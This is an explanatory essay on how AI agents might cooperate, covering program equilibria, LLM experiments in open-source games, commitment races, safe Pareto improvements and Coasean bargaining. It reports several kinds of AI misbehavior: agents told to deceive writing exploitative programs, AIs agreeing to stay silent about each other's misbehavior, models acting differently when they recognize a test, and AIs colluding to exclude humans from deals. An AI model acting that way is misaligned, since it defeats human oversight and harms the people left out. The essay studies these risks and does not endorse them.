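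Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry argument to settle, for their proof system, the open problem of what happens when Critch's version of FairBot meets CupodBot. Swapping the words "silent" and "confess" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since FairBot never stays silent against a program that confesses, FairBot confesses and CupodBot stays silent.

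FairBot may also fail to recognize an opponent that will stay silent. One such opponent confesses only if it can prove that it is facing CupodBot. Against FairBot, it finds no such proof and stays silent. To prove that the opponent will stay silent, FairBot has to show that its search fails, and that proof may be longer than FairBot's limit allows. Duclaux and colleagues found that whether the proof fits within the limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

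### Running the other program

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that doesn't need proofs. With a small probability, say 5%, it stays silent without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and makes the same move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but every program in the chain has a 5% chance of being the last. The chain contains 20 programs on average. The last one stays silent and all the others copy it, so both players stay silent.

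Against Oesterheld's program, a program that always confesses gets 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.1. That is much less than the 2 it could get by staying silent. This approach avoids the difficulties of proof, but it can need a lot of computing power. A chain of 20 simulations might be hard to run if each player were a superintelligence.

Neither proofs nor simulations have been easy to use in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs of any kind could read each other's source code. Analyzing the code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. A tournament the following year gave every program a safe way to simulate its opponent.

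### Good and bad agreements

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, game theorists' term for a result showing that a great many outcomes can be equilibria. In a two-player game, program equilibria can produce any average payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves, at random if necessary, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff.

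In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1, because either player can always confess. Mutual silence is therefore an equilibrium outcome, but so are many less equal ones. Suppose both players submit the same program, which has Cinque always stay silent and Tanya confess 40% of the time, but which confesses if the other program's text is different. Tanya gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 on average and Cinque gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If Cinque submits anything else, Tanya's program confesses and he gets at most 1.

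Code can bind an agent to threats as well as promises. Suppose A and B own 10 units each, and either can destroy 8 of the other's units by giving up 1 of its own. Ordinarily, B could ignore a threat from A, since A would only lose by carrying it out. But if A submits a program that destroys 8 of B's units unless B hands over 7, B keeps 3 by complying and 2 by refusing. So B complies, and A ends up with 17.

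The deal depended on readable code and left B much worse off. B could have protected itself by submitting a program that never pays before A submitted its own, since A would then lose by carrying out the threat. Agents that can make binding promises would still have to choose among equilibria.

Some enforcement methods reach fewer of these outcomes. Glass cites a 2025 paper by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer showing that simulation-based programs cannot reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

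### Language models as players and judges

Until recently, people wrote almost all the programs studied in this field. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read and write them. The researchers gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they replaced the strategies' class names with meaningless ones, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Models were less accurate at predicting strategies that involve randomness.

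Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximize their payoffs, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, each agent could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own.

The deceptive agents wrote more programs that tried to exploit or mislead their opponents, but they didn't do much better than those opponents. Agents of every kind did best against the honest ones. In a simulation where the more successful kinds spread, either a population of honest agents or one of deceptive agents could last in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player, the agents that simply maximized payoffs took over.

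This is only weak evidence that language models can use program equilibria. The players met repeatedly, so they could cooperate with variants of tit-for-tat, which don't require reading any code. The players' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterward. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones might read and write strategic code better.

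Glass replaces code with ordinary language. Each of nine players has a short document describing its strategy. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with another player or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' documents and works out what the dictator's strategy requires. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Because an extra unit matters less to a player that already has many, the recipient gains about five times as much from an equal split as the dictator loses.

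Some of the strategies and their total scores were:

| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other player would share with you | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperative players, unless they are too generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat the other player as it would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

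Selfish did worst because almost every other player refused to share with it. Generous did poorly because some players took from it. The coalition took from it on principle, because a player that shares with everyone also rewards selfish players.

The coalition and Chivalry also took from each other, because Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from Generous and the coalition punishes anyone who protects Generous. Each could read the other's strategy, and both favored cooperation, but they had conflicting rules for how to treat a third player.

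Two other language models agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the results don't depend much on which model was the judge. They do depend on the judge faithfully carrying out each strategy as its document described it, which gave players no opportunity to break their promises. When Mirror met itself, sharing and taking were equally consistent with its rule, and the judge chose sharing.

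### Secrets shared on conditions

Readable code can also help when agents have private information. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended program equilibrium to agents that can reveal what they know on condition that the other side's program will not misuse it.

Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 1, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has a secret weapon. A would win a war with probability 0.4 if B has the weapon and 0.8 if it doesn't. B can prove that it has the weapon only by showing A the design, but A could then build a defense that raises its chance of winning back to 0.8. So B keeps the design secret.

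A can make one demand. An unarmed B would give up as much as 0.9 of the territory, but an armed B would give up only 0.5. If A demands 0.5, B accepts either way and A gets 0.5. If A demands 0.9, an unarmed B accepts, but an armed B fights a war worth 0.3 to A, so A gets 0.6 on average. A therefore demands 0.9, and there is a 50% chance that B is armed and they go to war.

Now suppose A submits a program that will demand only 0.45 if B shows it a real design, and that cannot use the design for anything else. An armed B reads this program, shows the design and keeps 0.55, which is more than the 0.5 it would expect from war. A gets 0.45 instead of 0.3. If B is unarmed, it has no design to show, so A demands 0.9 as before. There is no war in either case, and neither side is worse off than without the program.

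DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for agents that can disclose information conditionally in this way. Such agents could therefore avoid some of the losses that private information causes, but only if the revealed information can be verified and the condition is binding. In the example, B needs to know that A won't remember the design after the deal is done.

### Whether the code can be relied on

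All these results assume that the code an agent shows is the code that runs. Tanya would like to show FairBot to Cinque but run a program that always confesses. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always swap programs like this without detection, readable code doesn't help. Leaving aside random choices of program, the possible outcomes are exactly the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would confess.

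But detection doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose Cinque's program confesses whenever he catches Tanya making a swap, and he catches her with probability d. If she swaps, she gets 3(1 − d) + d = 3 − 2d on average. If d is more than one half, this is less than the 2 she would get by being honest. A larger gain from swapping would require more reliable detection. The players could also run both programs on a neutral computer, although two superintelligences might struggle to build one that neither could tamper with.

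A neural network would also be harder to read than a program like FairBot. Levine notes that engineers often can't tell how a model reaches its decisions except by reading its written reasoning, and that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. Testing a model's behavior doesn't solve the problem, because a model that can recognize a test can behave differently everywhere else. Superintelligent agents might be much better at interpreting networks, but as with lie detection, the network they were reading might belong to another superintelligence.

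There are ways to avoid reading a network. Copies of the same model could compare files, as CliqueBot does, although they might still have different instructions. Or an agent could put the relevant assets under the control of a short program that others can read. Kimi K2 did something similar in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, where the readable program chose the moves and nobody had to understand the model. Handing control to a short program works well for money in escrow, but it would be harder to do with an entire army.

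Partial understanding might be enough for some agreements. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of programs that receive only a clue about their opponent's identity. A program cooperates if the clue makes it confident enough that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence and the clues were based on behavior, none cooperated if the clues removed 47% of the uncertainty, but all did at 48%. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify each other exactly.

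The exact thresholds mean little for real AIs, which could have far more than eight kinds of opponents. The simulation also shows that partial transparency is risky, because an opponent can exploit a program that cooperates without proof, which can't happen to FairBot.

An agent may also change after the others have read its code. Tanya's program only has to stay the same for a single move, but A might have to keep a peace treaty with B for centuries. If A's owners can rewrite it, or A can build a successor that doesn't follow the treaty, B can no longer rely much on the code it read. They could inspect each other regularly, but the inspections would have to be frequent enough to catch a change before A could finish an attack. A would also have to show B every copy of itself that could fight.

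Finally, an agent might not want others to read its code. FairBot is safe to show to anyone, but an agent whose code reveals the worst deal it would accept will probably be offered that deal. Code can also reveal weaknesses that a hacker could use. Being able to read another agent's code can be a disadvantage too. In Chicken, a driver whose program always goes straight will force a driver who reads that program to swerve.

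### Cooperation without trust

If agents could overcome these problems, they would need much less trust in each other, perhaps none, but they would probably cooperate more. Because their agreement would be enforced automatically, A and B could settle their dispute with a die and save $2 trillion between them, even if each was sure that the other would cheat at the first opportunity. Strangers could make deals that today require a long relationship or a court.

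The agents would still have to trust the neutral computer, the inspections and the rules of proof. They would also have to choose which programs to submit, and A could use that choice to demand 7 units from B.

More cooperation between AIs would not necessarily be good for anyone else. Tanya and Cinque, for example, robbed a bank, and the police would prefer them to confess. Duclaux and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which AIs are supposed to report each other's misbehavior but agree to stay silent. They suggest that developers should control how much AIs can learn about one another.

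Humans would also struggle to join these agreements. We can't show anyone our source code, and Levine warns that AIs that can read each other might reach agreements that humans can neither match nor detect. People could still put their money or property under the control of a readable program, but they would need other ways to make the rest of their promises believable.

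## Choosing one agreement among many

Suppose A and B can talk freely, prove what they say and bind themselves with code the other can read. Tennenholtz's folk theorem implies that they still have to choose one of many possible agreements, some much better for A and others much better for B.

### Two fair rules with different answers

A and B find 100 units of matter. If they can't agree on how to divide it, neither gets any. Each agent values every unit it can use equally, but A can use only 50, while B can use all 100.

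Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the gains, gives each agent 50. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, under which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. A could have hoped for 50 and B for 100, so B gets twice as much as A:

| Rule | A gets | B gets | Product of gains | A's fraction of its maximum | B's fraction of its maximum |
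|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 100% | 50% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 33⅓ | 66⅔ | 2,222 | 67% | 67% |

Both agents have a reasonable case. A can argue that both rules would give it 50 units if it could use all 100. Its limit only rules out divisions that nobody was going to choose, so it shouldn't lose 17 units because of that limit. B can reply that Nash's rule gives A everything it could use, while B has to give up half. Nash proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies A's principle and a few basic conditions that Kalai and Smorodinsky accept. More intelligent agents therefore won't find a rule that satisfies both A and B.

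Suppose A has bound itself to reject anything less than Nash's rule gives it, and B has done the same with the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. A demands 50 and B demands 66⅔, which add up to more than 100, so both get nothing. If they had adopted each other's rules, A would have demanded 33⅓ and B 50, leaving some matter unclaimed. Agents that choose a rule on principle, before they know whom they will meet, could end up in either situation.

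### Racing to commit

A and B could avoid the clash by comparing rules before binding themselves, but Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) explains why they might not wait. He writes that agents that choose entirely by expected consequences are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and also cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats themselves. Whichever agent binds itself first can therefore dictate terms to the other.

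Suppose that both agents can now use all 100 units, and that they would split them equally if neither could make commitments. Then each gains the ability to bind itself to demanding 80, but has to decide whether to do so without seeing what the other has done. Their payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| A commits | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken. In one equilibrium, each agent commits 60% of the time, so 36% of the time both do. Each gets 32 on average, compared with 50 before they could commit. In two other equilibria, one agent always commits and the other always waits, but A and B would disagree about which of them should wait.

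Committing "first" depends more on what an agent knows than on when it acts. An agent that has learned about its rival's commitment can only adapt to it, so each has a reason to bind itself before learning much about the other, and perhaps before thinking very hard. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution, while the other sets the limit at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war.

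Kokotajlo argues that even AGIs could make foolish commitments, because the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to do it well. Threats and damaging fights may be more common among AIs than they are among humans today, because humans are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, one of Kokotajlo's friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't have made herself do it, but an AI might be able to alter its code so that it would carry out such a threat. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to take them seriously.

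Delays make the race to commit more dangerous. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but the other might exploit that promise by demanding more. The farther apart the AIs are, the longer each would have to resist the temptation to lock in a demand first.

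### Making disagreement less destructive

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent could protect itself by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now hopes only that the proposed solution would stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

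An agent might also accept an excessive demand only some of the time, so that the other agent would do better by making a fair one. In the first example, A thinks 50 is fair and B demands 66⅔. If A accepts 74% of the time, B gets about 49 on average, so it would have done better to ask for 50. A commenter on CLR's research agenda expects smart agents to solve the problem with a policy that removes the incentive to threaten. The agenda's author replies that B may have committed itself expecting A to use a different policy. In that case, A and B would fail to agree 26% of the time, which is bad but much better than always failing.

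*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) proposes an approach that doesn't require a shared idea of fairness. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if it does this however the agents would otherwise have bargained. The rough idea is to make conflict less harmful but have the agents bargain as if it were as harmful as before.

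Suppose A and B replace their war, which destroys everything, with a limited contest that leaves each of them 25 units. By itself, this backfires, because committing is now better whatever the other agent does. It yields 80 instead of 50 if the other doesn't commit, and 25 instead of 20 if the other does, so both always commit and get 25. But suppose A and B bargain through delegates who are told to treat the contest as if it left them nothing. The delegates still each commit 60% of the time, so both commit in 36% of cases, and each agent now gets 25 in those cases instead of nothing. The average payoff rises from 32 to 41. A and B don't need to know how often their delegates will clash, because the change makes any clash less destructive and affects nothing else.

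A surrogate goal does something similar for threats. A could arrange to give in to threats against a worthless statue just as readily as to threats against its factories. If B finds the statue easier to attack, it will threaten the statue instead, and A will lose only the statue if the talks fail. Oesterheld first proposed this in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

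Programs can also renegotiate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies programs that follow their original plans unless those plans clash. If they do, each program proposes less destructive outcomes, and the programs accept one that both have proposed. Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. In the example, A and B would each get at least 20 after a clash.

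But there may be several safe improvements to choose from. If one contest would leave A with 30 and B with 20, and another would leave A with 20 and B with 30, the agents have a smaller version of their original dispute. Agents who expect a less harmful conflict might also demand more, much as insured drivers may take more risks. Their rivals might then refuse to take part.

Agents could also lose the option by accident. CLR imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) also show in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that it can be hard to work out whether a safe improvement exists. CLR still expects that advanced AIs will probably use these methods without being told to. If they do, their disagreements will be less destructive but won't disappear.

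### When making a deal costs almost nothing

A more optimistic view comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose A's factory earns it 60, but the smoke costs B 100. If B has a right to clean air, A would have to pay at least 100 for permission to pollute, so it closes the factory. If A has a right to pollute, B can pay it 80 to close the factory. The factory closes either way, which is the efficient outcome, meaning that no other arrangement would make one party better off without hurting the other. But if making and enforcing the deal costs 50, which is more than the 40 the two would gain from it, A keeps polluting. On this view, agents that could reduce these transaction costs to almost nothing would make every worthwhile deal.

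*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) applies this idea to AI agents that act for people and companies. Such agents may be able to compare prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that people keep them very cheaply. An agent could start negotiating a summer rental a year and a half ahead, with many landlords at once. It could also rank thousands of jobs for its user. Some of the best methods for matching workers with employers need such rankings, but few people have the patience to produce them.

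They don't claim that markets will become perfectly efficient. For example, job seekers with AI agents may send employers more applications than they can handle, and companies may find new ways to obscure their prices. They explicitly exclude superintelligence, so anyone who applies their argument to superintelligent agents has to check whether its assumptions still hold.

One assumption is that somebody has already defined the rights. In the factory example, if A has the right to pollute, A is 80 better off and B is 80 worse off. The factory closes no matter who has the right, but A and B have a strong reason to fight over it. Shopping agents can rely on existing property law, but two superintelligences that reach an unclaimed galaxy at the same time can't, and being able to bargain easily doesn't determine who owns what.

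The deals also need enforcement. Shahidi and colleagues discuss liability rules, digital identities and reputation systems, most of which rely on governments or platforms that have authority over the agents. Superintelligent agents would have to replace these with something like the readable code and mutual inspections described in the last section.

Finally, the parties have to disclose what a deal is worth to them. B would like to pretend that the smoke costs it only 65, so that A accepts a lower payment. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information to get better prices. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies even when making offers costs nothing, so cheaper negotiation can't remove this problem. People also may not know whether their own agent is being honest. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that users can't see whether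 an agent has an incentive to promote sponsored products.

### Whether prediction can replace taking part

Trivedi and colleagues argue in a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper that even a sufficiently capable AI can't skip the bargaining by predicting how everyone will behave and choosing its own actions accordingly. They call an AI "solipsistic" if its developers built it as though the world would not react to it.

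The opening example is set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three AI reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system is doing what its developers asked.

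The paper generalizes this into a "self-undermining" property. When an AI exploits a pattern in people's behavior more aggressively, it gains directly but also gives them more reason to change that behavior. Suppose extra phantom bookings would raise a reservation system's score by 2 points if the restaurants did nothing, but the restaurants' response lowers it by 3. Tests on old data would then show a 2-point gain, even though the score would actually fall by 1. The proof assumes that people's reactions hurt the AI by more than it gains directly. This is plausible for phantom bookings, but some reactions help, as when restaurants open more tables because an app has brought them customers.

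Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why better prediction wouldn't fix this. Nobody has data on how the world reacts to a system that has never existed. People also react to the predictions themselves. And there are too many possible combinations of behavior to model, especially when the others are modeling the AI in return.

The second reason needs some qualification, because a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Suppose a forecast that a candidate will get f% of the vote makes her supporters complacent, so that she gets 60 − 0.2f percent. If a trusted forecaster announces 60%, the candidate gets 48%, but a forecast of 50% is exactly right.

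Sometimes, however, more than one forecast would come true if people believed it. If depositors believe a forecaster who says that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. If they believe a forecast that the bank is safe, they leave their money there and it survives. Even a forecaster who knows the depositors perfectly can't deduce which forecast to announce, and the announcement determines which equilibrium they reach. Here the paper's claim is right, because the forecaster can't avoid taking part in the choice.

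How much the other limits matter depends on who is being predicted. Trivedi and colleagues cite financial markets, where decades of better modeling haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts. But traders compete against people of roughly similar ability. A superintelligence might predict humans far better than humans predict each other, and might struggle only with other superintelligences. Trivedi and colleagues also say that if capability were enough, these failures should have shrunk as models became more capable. Their evidence on language models comes from systems that are old by late 2026, so it tells us little about superintelligence.

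The paper also argues that even an AI that could predict everything would be imposing its choice on people who had no chance to contest it, contribute what they know or disagree about values. According to the paper, an arrangement works only as long as people accept it, and those who consider it illegitimate will resist it, evade it or withdraw.

This is a strong moral objection, but it works as a prediction only if people can still resist. Trivedi and colleagues treat legitimacy as a limit on what is feasible in an open society, and a superintelligence that had conquered the world would not face that limit. It might also gain people's acceptance by changing what they want, a danger the paper raises, and their acceptance would then be weak evidence of legitimacy. The argument works better between superintelligences of similar strength, because each could still refuse.

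Several of the paper's replies to critics are persuasive. Some critics say one well-aligned AI would be safer than many interacting ones. Trivedi and colleagues answer that a single AI would still have to operate among people, institutions and other software, and that nothing would catch its mistakes. Other critics expect competition to produce cooperation by itself. Trivedi and colleagues reply that this usually requires repeated dealings between identifiable partners and, in markets, also low transaction costs, clear rights and manageable side effects. Coase's argument needs most of these market conditions too. AI agents may be anonymous, and pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high together.

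Some critics want to rely on existing law. The paper replies that a capable AI can find gaps in the rules faster than regulators can close them. This is a real problem, but regulators could use AI too. Other critics note that AI has not yet caused a catastrophic failure of coordination. In response, the paper cites political polarization and the 2010 "flash crash" in the stock market, both harmful but well short of catastrophe. Its better answer is that by the time the harm is undeniable, the technology may be too entrenched to change.

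The paper's main conclusion, that a solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative, depends heavily on its definitions. Because the paper defines cooperation as a society's process of selecting equilibria, an AI that acts unilaterally falls outside cooperation by definition. The paper also describes the limiting case of a solipsistic superintelligence as one that can anticipate everything except the response to its own deployment. Few developers would expect a superintelligence to have this particular limitation, since it could learn about the problem by reading the paper.

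If cooperating is meant in the narrower sense of resisting a temptation, even an AI trained entirely on old data could do it. For instance, it could accept an even split when it could have held out for more. The paper's claim that such AIs would push societies into worse equilibria doesn't depend on how cooperation is defined, but it needs evidence about particular systems.

### Agreements at the expense of outsiders

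An agreement that is efficient for the parties who sign it can still be terrible for everyone else. If A and B both profit from the factory, and its smoke harms only humans who have no rights that A and B respect, the two AIs have no reason to negotiate over the smoke.

Stronger commitments can make exclusion worse. Suppose that A, B and humanity are dividing 100 units, and that any two of them can impose a division on the third. A and B might agree to take 50 each. Humanity could then offer A 60 and keep 40, and B could respond by offering A 70. Every possible division leaves some pair that could do better together, so a party that has been shut out always has another chance. But if A and B can bind themselves to each other before humanity makes its offer, humanity gets nothing. The example also assumes that humanity is strong enough to help impose a division, which might not be true.

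The commenter on Dai's 2019 post who warned against relying on the colonial powers' laws saw those powers as a later example of an old pattern. A tiger that attacks one human must be baffled when the whole band fights back. Hunter-gatherers who raid a village may be just as surprised when distant farmers send professional soldiers after them. The commenter expects AIs with different designs, goals and owners to similarly find a way to cut humans out of their deals, even if humans have told them to compete.

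History partly supports this. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, with no African representatives present. Thirty years later, many of the same powers were at war with each other. They had made an agreement that was disastrous for outsiders without merging, trusting each other or staying at peace for long, and superintelligences might be able to do the same.

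But the comparison doesn't show that the Europeans succeeded because they coordinated better. They also had better weapons and ships, and they often relied on local allies and soldiers. Rivalries between European powers sometimes helped the people they were trying to conquer. When Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, its army had weapons from France and Russia. Humans might hope to play rival AIs against each other in the same way, but AIs that were better at keeping their agreements with each other would give humans fewer opportunities to do so.

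## How better communication has changed human cooperation

Researchers have measured how cooperation changed after several sudden improvements in human communication. The evidence mostly suggests that good communication doesn't make cooperation unnecessary, since people who could communicate more easily didn't have less use for promises, penalties and reputations. But humans with telegraphs are very different from superintelligences that can read each other's code.

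### Talking before a social dilemma

Researchers can test how talking affects cooperation by having people play a social dilemma for money and letting only some of them talk first. Talking makes players more likely to cooperate, even though nothing they say binds them and players who cared only about their own winnings would ignore it. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) analyzed 35 years of published experiments with Prisoner's Dilemmas and found that pure self-interest usually failed to explain people's choices, and was worst at explaining how much language encouraged them to cooperate.

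*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who had communicated cooperated more than about 84% of those who hadn't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion (about 89%) and only 0.46 for written messages (about 68%). Communication also helped more in larger groups, which is surprising because more people have to agree. However, a later experiment found that group size made no difference.

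*Communication in Games*, Agranov's survey of such experiments, finds that the kind of message matters a great deal. Video calls worked as well as meeting in person, but sound alone did worse. Among written messages, free conversation worked best. When players could only announce what they intended to do, communication had little or no effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the standard theory, Tanya and Cinque exchange only announcements of this kind, so the theory is about right on this point. People must get something from a real conversation besides a statement of what the other player intends to do.

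Talking is less reliable when the players want different agreements. Agranov describes a game in which two players win only if they choose the same option, but each has a different favorite. Without talking, they matched 48% of the time. When one randomly chosen player could announce a choice, they matched 95% of the time. When both could, they matched only 55% of the time, presumably because each could announce their own favorite.

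In a related game, one member of a group of three has to volunteer for an unpleasant task. If one member can send a message, they usually say they won't do it, and one of the others then volunteers. The group gets the task done more reliably, but the sender gets the whole benefit.

Differences between players may also weaken the effect of talk in social dilemmas. In one experiment with a shared project, face-to-face discussion helped when players differed in either how much money they had or how much they gained from the project, but not when they differed in both. But in another experiment, where players with different amounts of money drew on a shared resource, seven of eight groups came close to the best possible result. Two superintelligences with different goals and resources would probably have less in common than any of these players.

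### Talk, fines and both

If talking could replace enforcement, adding penalties should make little difference to groups that can already talk. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this by comparing groups that could talk, groups whose members could punish each other, and groups that could do both.

Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes a game that resembles fishing in a shared lake. Eight players each divide their tokens between a safe investment and a common pool, which pays less per token as the players put more in. The group does best if it invests a total of 36 tokens in the pool. If the players care only about their own winnings, they will invest 8 each, or 64 in total, and the group will get only 39% of the gain it could have had.

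A simple formula reproduces these figures and shows how strong the temptation to cheat is. In this formula, each token in the pool earns 72 − X more than it would in the safe investment, where X is the total number of tokens in the pool. At 36 tokens, the group gains 36 × 36 = 1,296. If the members share equally, each invests 4.5 tokens and gains 162. A player with 10 tokens can cheat by investing them all and gain 305. A player with 25 tokens can invest 20 and gain 410, which leaves each of the others with a gain of only 92. Ostrom compares the players with 10 tokens to farmers cutting trees with handsaws, and those with 25 to farmers using chain saws.

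With 25 tokens each, groups got the following shares of the largest possible gain:

| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain | After paying for fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine each other | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine each other without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to allow fines | 93% | 90% |

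Fines worked very badly by themselves. Players had to pay a fee to fine someone, but they still did it far too often, sometimes apparently in revenge against people they suspected of fining them. Groups that had talked and voted for fines rarely needed them, so fines used up only 3 points of the possible gain, compared with 28 when fines were used alone. Some of this difference may arise because groups that vote to punish cheating already contain fewer cheats.

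When people had less to gain from cheating, talking was almost enough to make them cooperate. Groups whose members had 10 tokens each got 99% of the possible gain if they could talk before every round, and 34% if they couldn't. But when cheating was more profitable, people also used their conversations to set up penalties. This is some evidence that better communication doesn't make enforcement pointless, at least among people who have no other way to make their promises binding.

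### Why talk that binds nobody works

Talking may help people cooperate by helping them work out what would be best for the group. To test this, the researcher Moir simply told players in a shared-resource game which joint plan would earn the most. They overused the resource less in the next round, then went back to their old behavior. Ostrom concludes that players also need to agree on the plan, learn to trust each other, and be able to scold cheats. In the experiments where players could talk, they could see that somebody had cheated but not who, so they criticized the unknown cheat in front of the whole group.

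He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to measure how much each of three explanations contributes to the effect of communication on cooperation. In their experiment, talking face to face raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute roughly 74% of this, or about 41 points, to people judging whether their partner is the cooperative type and acting accordingly. They also considered whether people cooperate because they feel closer to someone they have talked to, or because they don't like to break a promise.

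How well a promise wins trust seems to depend on how people make it. Agranov describes a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. When the second player could write freely, the messages were somewhat effective at winning trust. In a later version, the second player could only send a ready-made promise to do the right thing, and it had no effect. Perhaps people learn more from a promise when the other person had to think of it.

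Talking also helps people cooperate by making them loyal to their group. In 1988 John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes randomly divided strangers into two small groups and gave them money that they could keep or give away. A few minutes of discussion within a group made its members much more generous when their gifts went to their own group, but not when the gifts went to the other one.

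None of this refutes the argument that Tanya does better by confessing, because the experimenters control only the money, and players may also care about keeping their word.

An artificial agent would respond to talk as people do only if it had similar motives. Developers might train an AI to dislike breaking its word, and nonbinding conversations would then be useful to it for much the same reason they are to people. But an agent that wanted only paperclips would break a promise whenever doing so led to more paperclips. Exchanging messages with members of a group would also give it no obvious reason to become loyal to that group.

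Recognizing cooperative partners may carry over better to superintelligences, because it doesn't depend on guilt or loyalty. FairBot does something similar when it looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate. But people judge each other by faces, voices and choice of words, and a superintelligence could presumably produce whatever words a trustworthy agent would use. Other superintelligences would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as code they could check.

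### The telegraph and the price of cotton

Laboratory games last an hour or two and are played for small amounts of money. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) examines how better communication affects an entire market by studying the first lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic.

In the 1860s merchants bought cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool, where they sold it to textile mills. They had to guess what the cotton would be worth when it arrived, using news from Liverpool that was usually about ten days old because it came by steamship. In one example from Steinwender's summary of the research for LSE, the price in Liverpool rose sharply on September 30, but the price in New York didn't change that day.

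The cable began working on July 28, 1866, and reduced the delay to about a day. Engineers had already failed four times in almost ten years, so merchants could not have planned for the date. This makes it easier to tell the effect of the cable from the effects of other changes. Steinwender collected prices, shipments and news reports for every working day in the year before and the year after:

| | Before the cable | After the cable |
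|---|---|---|
| Average age of news from Liverpool, in working days | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Average price gap, in pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Average daily exports from New York to Liverpool, in bales | 460 | 632 |

The average price gap fell by 35%, and its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93%. Steinwender estimates that the improvement was worth about 8% of the value of American cotton exports each year.

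The American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, so the cotton trade might have been recovering anyway. But the price gap also became more erratic when bad weather delayed the mail ships and when the cable temporarily broke down. These delays had nothing to do with the recovery, so they are good evidence that the gap depended on the age of the news. The cable did not make the cotton travel any faster, so the study isolates the effect of information fairly well.

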